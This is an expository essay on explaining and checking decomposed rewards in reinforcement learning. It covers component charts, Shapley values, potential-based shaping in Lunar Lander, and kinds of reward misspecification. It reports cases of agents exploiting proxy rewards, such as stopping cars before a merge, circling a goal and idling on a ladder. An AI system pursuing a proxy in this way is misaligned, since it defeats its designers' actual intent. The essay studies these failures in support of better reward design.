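The plots can be informative when read with that in mind. MacGlashan and colleagues followed a simulated two-legged robot over an obstacle course. Its reward had components for forward progress, falling, effort and keeping its head steady. For most of one run, forward progress had more influence than falling. Falling had more influence when the robot was about to fall into a pit, until it steadied itself, and again later when it got stuck. MacGlashan and colleagues interpreted the later change as a preference for standing over falling when the robot can't move forward.

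Early in training, the penalty for falling influenced the robot much more than forward progress did, and the robot expected almost no forward reward. An untrained robot is far more likely to fall than to walk, so it can learn to stand still. To test whether the penalty was slowing the robot's progress, MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it close to 1 over a million training updates. Over the first 200,000 updates, robots trained this way made significantly more forward progress than those trained with a constant weight. This is stronger evidence than the plots because it comes from changing the reward and training again. However, the result concerns the speed of learning, and the robot eventually learned a good policy with a constant weight too.

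The plots for Lunar Lander are harder to interpret. The crash penalty had a high influence only at first, while the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed had a large influence throughout. MacGlashan and colleagues suspect that the agent relied too much on shaping. Several other components never had much influence, and might have been either unnecessary or in need of more attention. The metric can't be used to tell which, because it doesn't show how an agent trained without the component would behave.

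MacGlashan and colleagues themselves state that component values describe what to expect under the one policy the agent has learned, and do not predict what happens after retraining with other weights. The fork shows how far off such a prediction can be. If we multiply danger by a weight $w$, the current component values make left worth 2 and right worth $3 - 2w$, which suggests that the agent will switch to right once $w$ drops below 0.5. But a retrained agent goes left at every weight, and below $w = 0.8$ it takes X instead of Y. A designer who relied on the chart would expect the agent's first choice to change, and would not foresee the change in what it takes in the room.

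### Influence and benefit

Retraining is the direct way to find out what a component does, but there is still more than one effect to measure. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish explanations of an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions. Their earlier paper gives the example of a driver at a junction who turns left on seeing a road sign and right otherwise, where both routes are equally short. The sign determines which way the driver turns but doesn't help them arrive sooner.

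*LocusRL* (2026) reports a similar gap in training. An agent playing a competitive game received a reward for the final result and further rewards along the way, based on hand-written rules. Reversing the sign of the rule-based reward severely damaged play in all three training runs, but with its original sign, that reward produced no better play than rewarding the final result alone.

In other cases a component matters mostly because it helps the agent learn. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) removed components that its design method had rated as highly uncertain and retrained the agents. Performance fell by 19, 83 and 51 per cent in three comparisons. Agents trained with the components had discovered critical states sooner and wasted less time exploring. An influence plot of the finished agent could fail to show this, because it covers only the agent's current decisions.

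### A reward that is not a sum of its parts

So far the reward has been a sum of named components. Sometimes a designer has two concerns but writes a reward in which the value of one depends on the other. A small example is the Hungry Thirsty domain, which Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) built in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* to study which rewards make an agent succeed. An agent moves around a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating keeps it from being hungry for one step. Drinking quenches its thirst, which returns with probability 0.1 at every step. A thirsty agent cannot eat. The agent's success is the number of steps during which it is not hungry.

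A designer could give the agent a reward of 1 for each step on which it is not hungry. This reward can be split into a hunger part, which equals the whole reward, and a thirst part, which is always 0. Under the best policy, the agent still goes back and forth to the water, because it has to drink before it can eat. A chart of the two parts would show nothing for thirst, although thirst determines where the agent goes.

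Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 rewards that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Many led to more eating over the agent's lifetime than any reward based on hunger alone. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses the domain to study how experts design rewards. It gives the reward as −0.05 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it is only hungry, 1.0 when it is only thirsty, and 0.5 when it is neither.

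Can one split this reward into a hunger part and a thirst part? If so, each part would have one value when the need is present and another when it is absent. "Both" plus "neither" would then contain the same four values as "hungry only" plus "thirsty only", so the two sums would have to be equal. They are not:

$$-0.05 + 0.5 = 0.45, \qquad -0.01 + 1.0 = 0.99$$

This reward can't be written as the sum of a hunger part and a thirst part. The difference between the sums, −0.54, is the interaction, which is the joint effect of removing both needs minus the effects of removing each one separately. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) gives the usual interpretation, that two things are worth more together if their interaction is positive and are redundant if it is negative. Here the effect is stronger than redundancy, because relieving thirst when the agent isn't hungry lowers the reward by 0.5, whereas a redundant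 change would add nothing.

### Dividing up the interaction

Going from both needs to neither raises the reward by 0.55, but thirst's contribution depends on which need is counted first. Quenching thirst first raises the reward from −0.05 to −0.01, a contribution of +0.04. Quenching it after the other need has been met lowers the reward from 1.0 to 0.5, a contribution of −0.5.

A common way to settle such disputes is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of a cooperative game. One adds the players in every possible order, notes how much each adds on joining, and averages. With $n$ players and $v(S)$ as the outcome for a group $S$, the share of player $i$ is

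$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the players in $S$ come before $i$. With two players, this is the plain average of joining first and joining last.

| Order of counting | Thirst | Hunger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst first | +0.04 | +0.51 | +0.55 |
| Hunger first | −0.50 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
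| Shapley value | −0.23 | +0.78 | +0.55 |

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) explains that this averaging method, the Shapley value, is the only one that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who contribute identically get equal shares, a player who never changes the outcome gets nothing, and each player's shares add up when two games are added together. Anyone who accepts these conditions has to accept −0.23 as the share for thirst.

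But the average hides that relief from thirst raises the reward in one situation and lowers it in the other. It also weights both situations equally, although the agent was almost always hungry. For that reason, Singh and colleagues measured the thirst penalty only while it was hungry. Measured this way, the best reward has a thirst penalty of 0.04. Success peaked at this value, and every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst. An agent trained on the best reward walked back and forth between food and water, but someone who saw only the Shapley value of −0.23 would think that this reward discourages drinking.

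The average is even stranger given the domain's rules, because half of it comes from an order the agent can never follow. The order that gives thirst −0.5 requires a hungry and thirsty agent to satisfy its hunger first, but thirst prevents it from eating. The agent can become thirsty just as it eats, but by the time it has gone to the water and drunk, it is hungry again.

The same difficulty occurs wherever effects multiply. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers the function $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ with all three inputs equal to 1 and all three averaging 0. Each input gets an equal Shapley share, although changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ has twice the effect of changing $x_1$. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects more generally that when a function is the product of independent inputs that average 0, all inputs get equal shares whatever their values, so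 an input of 10 gets the same share as an input of 0.1. It concludes that Shapley values match intuitions about importance well when effects add up, but much less well when they don't.

### Preferential independence

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several attributes, have long asked when they can validly score each attribute separately and add the scores. Their central condition is preferential independence. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain that this means preferences over some attributes, including the trade-offs among them, do not depend on the levels of the others. With three or more attributes, an additive score that ranks the options correctly exists if and only if every group of attributes is independent of the rest in this way. The two-attribute case also requires a further condition on trade-offs.

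The RDX uses the same idea when it drops delivery from the comparison between $a$ and $b$. Delivery is equal for both actions, and adding the same amount to two sums can't change their ranking. If the robot's safety mattered more when it carried a parcel, ignoring delivery would be harder to justify.

People's preferences often violate the condition. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, mention diners who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so no score for the wine alone can be right. Someone who likes variety may want steak tomorrow after pizza today, but pizza tomorrow after steak today. The best Hungry Thirsty reward has the same structure. It ranks being thirsty below not being thirsty when the agent is hungry, and above it when the agent is not hungry. Because the order flips, no rescaling that keeps the ranking of the four rewards can turn them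 into a sum of separate hunger and thirst terms.

Preferential independence is not enough, however, for an agent that learns from rewards. Smith and Dyer describe a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length, and a term for consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and leaves the ranking of lives unchanged. Taking logarithms of rewards can change the ranking, because the agent adds rewards up over time. Rewards of 1 and then 100 add up to more than two rewards of 20, but their base-10 logarithms add up to 2, compared with about 2.6 for the two rewards of 20, so the preference reverses.

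Rewards therefore have to meet a stricter condition, which Smith and Dyer call difference independence. An improvement in one attribute must be worth the same whatever the levels of the others. The condition fails in their example because better health is worth more in a longer life. Comparing 0.45 with 0.99 tests this condition. A reward can fail it even when no ranking flips. If the reward for "thirsty only" were 0.3 instead of 1.0, quenching thirst would always be an improvement, but it would be worth 0.04 to a hungry agent and 0.2 to one that isn't hungry.

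According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many decision analysts blame such failures on badly chosen attributes. If a person likes variety, for instance, variety should be a separate attribute. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a reward component may be any function of the state, so designers can do the same with rewards. The Hungry Thirsty reward equals exactly −0.05, plus 0.04 when the agent is not thirsty, plus 1.05 when it is not hungry, minus 0.54 when it is neither hungry nor thirsty. All the equations for component values apply to this sum. But the last component has no everyday name, and a reader who looks only at the thirst bar will see a small bonus for not being thirsty, even when the agent is not hungry and not being thirsty lowers its reward by 0.5.

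## Is there only one correct way to split a reward?

A reward that is a sum can be written as a sum in endless ways. Take any function $f$ of the state and action, add it to one component and subtract it from another:

$$R'_1 = R_1 + f, \qquad R'_2 = R_2 - f$$

The total stays the same for every action in every state, so the same policies are optimal, but the component values change. If $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of $f$, then $Q_1$ rises by $F^{\pi}$ and $Q_2$ falls by the same amount.

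Suppose someone records action Y at the fork as food 6 and danger −4, where the original table had food 2 and danger 0.

| Path | Food | Danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then X | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Left, then Y | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Right | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The best policy still goes left and takes Y, but the RDX of left over right has changed from food −1 and danger +2 to food +3 and danger −2. The agent now appears to accept danger to get food, whereas in the old chart it appeared to give up food to avoid danger. Other choices of $f$ can produce any two numbers that add up to 1, such as food +101 and danger −100.

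Watching the agent would not reveal which table it learned from. In drQ, the component updates add up to an ordinary Q-learning update of the total, so two agents that start with the same totals and make the same random moves will behave identically even during training. HRA is an exception because it maximises each component separately. Its value for left is 6 with the original table and 2, the correct figure, with the new one.

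Retraining without a component doesn't settle which split is correct either. With the original table, an agent trained without food still goes left. With the new table it goes right, because the danger there is only −2, while the best it can get on the left is −4. Both experiments are sound, but they remove different quantities, both called "food".

### What the names add

If "food" means units of food eaten and Y provides two units, then the 6 in the second table is wrong. Component charts can be useful because their values can be checked against their names in this way. But the agent doesn't use the names when it adds up its values and picks the highest total. The explanation depends on the names, and they mean something only if a person has made sure that each component measures what its name describes.

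A designer can split the same reward in several ways and still name every component accurately. Juozapaitis and colleagues split the Lunar Lander reward into eight components, while MacGlashan and colleagues split it into nine because they counted each leg's contact with the ground separately. Such choices can change an MSX. Suppose an action has an advantage of 5 on crashes and 2 on each of four shaping rewards, and a disadvantage of 4 on fuel. The crash advantage alone outweighs the fuel disadvantage, so it forms $\text{MSX}^{+}$. If the designer merges the four shaping rewards into one, their combined advantage is 8, so shaping forms $\text{MSX}^{+}$ instead and becomes the main reason given for the action.

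### Shaping rewards with a bar of zero

Shaping rewards show how little a component's bar may reveal about its role in training. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied how designers can add such rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that might, for example, be higher closer to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

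$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses it when it moves back. Adding this reward never changes the set of optimal policies. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other change, except rescaling the reward, can make the agent learn a worse policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

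To find the component value of potential-based shaping, add up its discounted rewards over an episode of $N$ steps. Each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the term for the final state is zero, the component value is

$$Q_F^{\pi}(s,a) = -\Phi(s)$$

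This is the same for every action because they all start from the same state. The shaping bar in any RDX is therefore zero, and so is the component's influence.

Suppose the room to the left of the fork has a potential of 5 and all other states have 0. The agent gets +5 for entering the room and −5 for leaving it, whether by X or by Y, so the shaping value of left is 0, the same as for right. But early in training, the agent hasn't learned about the −5, so it estimates the shaping value of left at +5. This draws it into the room, where it can discover Y. Shaping may be why the agent found the best path so quickly, but its influence doesn't appear in the finished agent's RDX.

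### Conditions on discounting and endings

This result holds only if the shaping formula uses the same discount factor as the agent and the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ vanishes. In a task that never ends, the term shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when time runs out.

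Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that shaping can change an agent's choice when the final state's potential is not zero. An agent can end an episode in one of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent compares $1000\gamma$ with $100 + 10\gamma$, so it chooses the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. Setting the last shaping reward to zero does not solve the problem, because the states just before the end can have unequal potentials too. The potential of the final state itself must be zero, so that the last step cancels whatever the agent has gained from shaping.

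A designer might also leave $\gamma$ out of the formula and pay the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If the agent still discounts future rewards, the terms no longer cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t) + \gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_N)$$

The middle term contributes a small amount for every state the agent passes through, equal to $1-\gamma$ times the state's potential. Different actions lead through different states, so the shaping bar can be nonzero.

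### Shaping in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that shaping rewards "almost entirely governed" their trained landers. One chart compared firing the main engine with doing nothing in a state near the landing pad, where they thought avoiding a crash should matter most. The shaping rewards for speed and distance to the pad dominated the MSX. They found the same pattern at other decision points and warned that designers ultimately want the agent to optimise the environment's own reward. The plots of MacGlashan and colleagues, which average ten training runs with a different algorithm, also show a large influence from shaping.

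Both groups used a discount factor of 0.99. If the shaping had met the two conditions and the agents had learned exact values, all these bars would have been zero. The environment's source code, *lunar_lander.py* by Oleg Klimov, shows why they need not be. It calculates a potential

$$\Phi = -100\,d - 100\,v - 100\,|\theta| + 10\,\ell_1 + 10\,\ell_2$$

where $d$ is the distance to the pad, $v$ the speed and $\theta$ the tilt, all in the simulator's own units. Each $\ell$ is 1 if that leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. At every step, the code pays the plain change in $\Phi$, without a discount factor. On the last step it replaces the whole reward with +100 if the lander has come to rest, or with −100 if it has crashed or left the frame. This removes the last shaping reward but doesn't take back the potential the lander has built up, which is the remedy that Grześ showed to be insufficient.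 The shaping therefore fails both conditions. The same applies to each separate shaping component, since each one is the change in one part of $\Phi$.

The missing discount factor alone can produce a visible bar. Suppose braking now earns 10 points of speed shaping that the agent would otherwise earn 20 steps later. The later points are worth $10 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 8.2$, so the speed bar for braking now is +1.8, whereas with correct potential-based shaping it would be zero.

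The crash bar may also be small when crashing matters a lot, because one action in Lunar Lander lasts only a fiftieth of a second. A competent lander that fails to fire its engine on one step can fire it on the next and still land safely. Its expected crash penalty is then nearly the same whether or not it fires on that step, even if it would crash if it never braked.

### Does a dominant shaping bar show a distorted objective?

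A large shaping bar does not prove that shaping has changed the agent's choice. Suppose the RDX of firing the engine over doing nothing is shaping +5, crash +1 and fuel −0.3. $\text{MSX}^{+}$ contains only shaping, but the other two entries add up to +0.7, so the agent would still fire the engine without shaping. If the crash entry were 0, those two entries would add up to −0.3. Assuming the values are accurate, the agent would then fire only because of shaping, and would earn 0.3 points less of the unshaped reward than if it did nothing in this state.

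The sum of the other entries is therefore a better test than the size of the shaping bar. But it only compares the agent's choice with the unshaped reward, which may differ from the intended objective, as it does in Lunar Lander. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the task as landing in the centre of the landing zone with as little fuel as possible. Yet the code gives +100 for coming to rest anywhere inside the frame, and landing outside the pad is possible, according to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation. Only the shaping reward for distance gives the agent a reason to land on the pad.

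That reason is quite strong. A lander that comes to rest halfway between the pad and the edge of the frame, at the same height as the pad, ends with a potential 50 points lower than one that rests on the pad. Without discounting, it receives 50 points less shaping reward, which is more than the fuel penalty for a typical landing, roughly 30 points according to a comment in the code. The component called shaping therefore contains part of the objective. If a designer corrected it to meet both conditions, the agent would lose this incentive and might land wherever it would use the least fuel.

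Neither group reports retraining its lander without shaping. If such an agent landed in the same way, that would be good evidence that shaping had only helped it learn. If it landed somewhere else, shaping had probably changed what it was trying to achieve. But it might never learn to land, since the landing bonus comes only at the end, and we would learn little about the objective from that failure. Retraining with corrected potential-based shaping would avoid this problem, because it guides the agent while keeping the same best policies as the unshaped reward. If agents trained this way consistently landed differently from the original ones after enough training, the difference would come from the part of the original shaping that doesn't cancel.

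### When a component rewards a means as if it were an end

The designer wants a landing on the pad for its own sake, but wants slow, upright flight mostly as a means to a safe landing. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study what happens when a means is rewarded as if it were valuable in itself.

They write $r$ for the reward that expresses what a person wants for its own sake, and $V_*$ for the value of each state under the best policy. $V_*$ measures how much more reward, compared with the long-run average, the agent can expect from that state onwards. A state can have no reward but a high value because it leads somewhere good. A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates the two if there are numbers $c > 0$, $k$ and $\beta$, with $0 < \beta \le 1$, such that

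$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. The constants $c$ and $k$ rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't change how it ranks policies.

Their main example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on reaches the instrumental state with a small probability $\epsilon$. There the reward is −1, and the agent can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal state, which gives a large reward $M$, and then back to the common state. The best policy always moves on, while the worst stays in the instrumental state forever and gets −1 at every step.

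Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight conflation can lead to the worst policy. For any minimum degree of conflation above zero, the policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1 once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. For example, suppose $M = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.01$, and the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental state a reward of 5. Under the proxy, staying there earns 5 per step, while always moving on earns only about 1.03 per step because the agent spends nearly all its time trying to leave the common state. The agent therefore stays and gets a true average reward of −1, instead of the roughly 0.97 it would get by moving on.

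Suppose the designer splits this proxy into a goal component of 100 and two components in the instrumental state, a cost of −1 and a "progress" bonus of 6. Moving on would bring the agent to the goal once but keep it away from the instrumental state for about 101 steps. Without discounting, the RDX of staying over moving on is therefore progress +606, cost −101 and goal −100. A reader who knows that progress is only a means can see that something is wrong. The MSX is less helpful because it leaves out the goal. Progress alone forms $\text{MSX}^{+}$, and cost, as the larger disadvantage, forms $\text{MSX}^{-}$.

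The same function can be harmless or very harmful, depending on how the designer uses it. If $V_*$ is the potential in a correct shaping reward, the agent gains reward by entering the instrumental state but loses it later, so its best policy doesn't change. If $V_*$ is itself the reward, the agent receives that reward again for every step it stays there. Marklund and colleagues mention a simulated bicycle from a 1998 experiment that earned rewards for moving closer to a goal and learned to circle it without ever arriving.

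They find that an environment is prone to this failure when the agent cannot visit the most rewarding states often but can easily return to other states that have a high value and a low reward. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key that it needs to complete the level. Completing the level ends the game, but nothing limits how long the agent can stand on the ladder. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

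Learned rewards are prone to conflation because people tend to judge a short clip of behaviour partly by what they expect it to lead to, while a common method for learning rewards assumes that they judge only what happens within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps this way, the method learns $V_*$ plus a constant as the reward, given unlimited data and enough different comparisons. This is complete conflation ($\beta = 1$). Their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and the researchers expect real rewards to match their definition only loosely. The ladder suggests that the problem isn't confined to toy examples, but doesn't show how common it is.

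### Splits that a network learns

A designer chose the components discussed so far. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find them from the total reward alone. Their method, R-Mask, learns several masks that each select part of the information in a game's screen. It predicts one part of the reward from each masked view and trains these predictions to add up to the total.

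This requirement alone can't determine the split, because the network could assign the whole reward to one part and zero to the others. Lu and colleagues therefore added training goals that favour masks which select little information and overlap as little as possible. Without these goals, a similar network focused on irrelevant objects, such as a bird flying past. The result thus depends on the assumption that good components each use a small and separate part of the screen.

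In the game Gopher, the agent earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. The researchers already knew these rewards, so they could match each learned part to its event by hand. They also measured fidelity, the share of decisions that stay the same when the agent has only the masked information. Adding the goals for small and separate masks raised fidelity from 80 to 85 per cent in Gopher but lowered it from 88 to 66 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man.

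The rewards in Ms. Pac-Man depend on each other, because eating an energy pill lets the agent eat ghosts for more points. Lu and colleagues report that such dependence made the reward predictions less accurate. Fidelity measures whether the masks keep the information the agent needs to make decisions. A split could have high fidelity and still assign part of the ghost reward to the pills.

### Splits that a language model writes

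*TalkToAgent* has a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, rewrite the reward function's code, which offers more to work with than a stream of totals. A second instance of the model checks the new code against the request, and a third suggests repairs if the code fails. The test case was a system of four connected water tanks with a controller that had to keep the two lower tanks at set levels. Its reward was

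$$r = -\big[\,100\,e_1^2 + 100\,e_2^2 + \lVert \Delta u\rVert^2\,\big]$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors in the two water levels and $\Delta u$ is the change in the pump settings. The formula already consists of three terms with clear meanings, so this is an easy case for automatic splitting.

*TalkToAgent* gives no error rate for its reward split. Its measured tests covered other tasks. GPT-4.1 matched about 97 per cent of 90 sample questions to the right explanation tool, and a separate experiment counted how often the system failed to write code for alternative controllers. For the reward split, the paper presents an example in which the chart shows the controller first reducing the error in one tank and later in both. This example shows that the output can be readable.

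An automatic check that the new components add up to the original reward would catch a missing term or a wrong sign, but both tables for the fork would pass it. A second check could test the names by changing one quantity, such as the water level in one tank, while holding everything else fixed, and confirming that only the component named after it changes.

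## Which errors in a reward can its components reveal, and which do they hide?

A component chart can have accurate values and a sensible split and still describe a reward that the designer got wrong. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort such mistakes into three kinds. A reward has the wrong weights when it measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. It has the wrong concept, which they call an ontological error, when it uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of travel time. It has the wrong scope when it measures a quantity over too small an area or too short a time. These mistakes look very different in a chart, even if every bar is correct and the agent does pursue its reward.

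### Wrong weights

Suppose the designer of the fork wants food and danger to count equally but gives danger a weight of 0.5 by mistake.

| Path | Food | Danger (weighted) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then X | 6 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| Left, then Y | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Right | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The agent still goes left, but in the room it now takes X. The RDX of left over right changes from food −1 and danger +2 to food +3 and danger −1.5, so the agent takes the same first action for the opposite reason. Someone who watched only that action would miss the change, but a reader of the chart would see, one step before the agent takes X, that it is accepting danger for food.

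The chart doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because a designer who considered danger half as important would get the same bars from a correct reward. To recognise the error, the reader has to know the intended weights, or at least that this trade is unacceptable. Smaller errors are harder to spot. With a danger weight of 0.9, the agent still takes Y, and the RDX is food −1 and danger +1.8, which looks almost the same as the correct chart.

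Readers also need to know whether the bars show weighted or raw values. The raw danger values of left and right are now −5 and −2, so a raw RDX would show food +3 and danger −3. These add up to 0, which wrongly suggests that the agent had no reason to prefer either action, when the weighted total favours left by 1.5. Weighted bars explain the choice, but they can make a serious danger look small. A bar of −0.5 could stand for a raw danger of −0.5 at full weight or −50 at a weight of 0.01. Printing the raw value and the weight next to each weighted bar would prevent both misreadings.

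One way to judge weights is to turn them into trade-offs people have opinions about. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that train driving agents and studied ten of them in detail. For nine of those, they could calculate the total reward for a trip in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and for one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher.

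They then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward would favour leaving it parked. Let $G$ be the total reward of a trip and $p$ the probability of a safe arrival at which driving and parking are equally good:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrival}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

If parking is worth 0, arriving 10 and crashing −90, then $p$ is 0.9. This reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. For a car that crashes on one trip in twenty, a component chart would show arrival +9.5 and crashes −4.5. Both bars are correct, and the crash bar even looks substantial, but one has to convert it into crashes per trip to see how reckless the trade is. By this measure, none of the nine published rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed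 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was meant for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

A harsh crash penalty can keep an agent that is just starting to learn from moving at all. Knox and colleagues suggest gradually raising the penalty's weight to its true value, as MacGlashan and colleagues did with the penalty for falling in their walking robot.

Some weight errors are hard to miss. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), revising the reward left a driving agent with no successful runs. The language model GPT-5.2 attributed this to penalties that far outweighed the rest of the reward, especially those for jerky driving and straying from the lane. The failed runs had already shown that something was wrong, and the diagnosis narrowed down where to look.

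But strange behaviour can also come from insufficient training rather than a faulty reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a small grid world in which the researchers rewarded the agent for falling into a pit. With a reward of 20, falling in is the best policy, and the agent learned it in all ten runs. With a reward of 5, it is not, but an insufficiently trained agent fell in anyway. The researchers at first mistook this for reward hacking. A chart of the agent's own estimates would show a higher value for falling in in both cases, so one has to calculate the optimal policy to tell them apart.

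### Wrong concepts

Pan and colleagues simulated a highway that cars join from a ramp. A learning agent controlled a few of the cars, and the rest followed a standard model of human driving. The true objective included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks learned to stop their cars before the merge. The cars already on the highway, which were far more numerous, no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose. But the average commute got much longer because of the people in the stopped cars.

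For example, suppose nine cars are on the highway and a tenth is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, it drives at 80 km/h and the others at 90, for an average of 89. If it stops on the ramp, the others drive at 100 km/h and the average is 90. The stopped car lowers the average speed by only a tenth, however long it waits, but its travel time keeps growing.

The RDX of stopping over merging is therefore +1 for speed. If the designer has labelled this bar "traffic flow", the reader will conclude that the agent stops to improve the flow of traffic. "Average speed of all cars" is a better label because it names the measurement instead of its purpose, and a careful reader might then ask what the slowest car is doing. Testing the component by changing one quantity at a time would not reveal the error, because speeding up any single car raises the average speed and shortens the average commute.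 The two measures conflict only when some cars speed up while others slow down.

Checking how well the proxy correlates with the true reward would have caught this case but missed others. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of a policy. It was negative when the proxy was average speed in the merging task and positive in every other case they tested, including some where optimising the proxy lowered the true reward.

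Whether a concept is wrong can also depend on whose objective counts. In another simulation, an agent gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes and earned reward for keeping the medical risk low. Pan and colleagues judged the treatment from the perspective of a patient with little money who wants the lowest expected cost. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so, and the larger network's treatment cost more overall. A bar labelled "medical risk" would be accurate here, and many doctors would consider low medical risk the right thing to reward.

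### Concerns without a bar

Pan and colleagues also count leaving a concern out of the proxy reward as an ontological error. In their COVID simulation, the agent decides how strict a city's social distancing rules are. The true reward covers public health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy leaves out political cost. Agents with larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average strictness of the rules low. Pan and colleagues note that strict rules may provoke unrest when few people can see signs of infection.

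A chart of this agent's values could show early rules as better for both health and the economy. The MSX would then be empty because there would be no disadvantage to outweigh, and the decision would look uncontroversial. The reader would have to think of politics on their own.

Knox and colleagues recommend checking a reward against a list of the outcomes that matter. For driving, their list includes progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. A reward gives no credit or penalty for outcomes it leaves out, so an agent rewarded for progress but not comfort, for example, may accelerate and brake hard. Knox and colleagues treat a missing item as a warning rather than proof of a flaw. Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot example also shows that a reward can omit a room without ranking any two policies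 in the wrong order.

People often leave out what they take for granted. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro and expects to pass certain landmarks on the way, so doesn't mention them. The agent plans a trip underground. If the tourist then checked a chart of the plan's components, the lack of a bar for landmarks would seem natural, because the tourist would still expect to pass them anyway.

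Tulli and colleagues formalise this with bottlenecks, the states that every route to the goal must pass through. An unstated wish is likely to be a bottleneck in the person's picture of the world but not in the agent's. Their method collects the bottlenecks from a set of possible pictures the person might have, and the agent asks the person about them when it can't find a plan sure to satisfy every wish the person may have. The method can only find wishes that come from a picture in that set.

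People can also judge whole courses of behaviour, including aspects that no component covers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences among sample trajectories. In a test with 11 people in the Hungry Thirsty domain, participants picked rewards that produced good policies 41 per cent more often when they had access to the score.

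### Wrong scope

A component with the wrong scope can still be accurate about what it measures. Pan and colleagues describe a city that monitors traffic speed only on highways because it can't afford to monitor every road. An agent trained on this measure could push congestion onto local streets, and the speed bar would correctly show faster highways. In their experiment, the proxy measured speed only near the merge, and larger neural networks again lowered the true reward.

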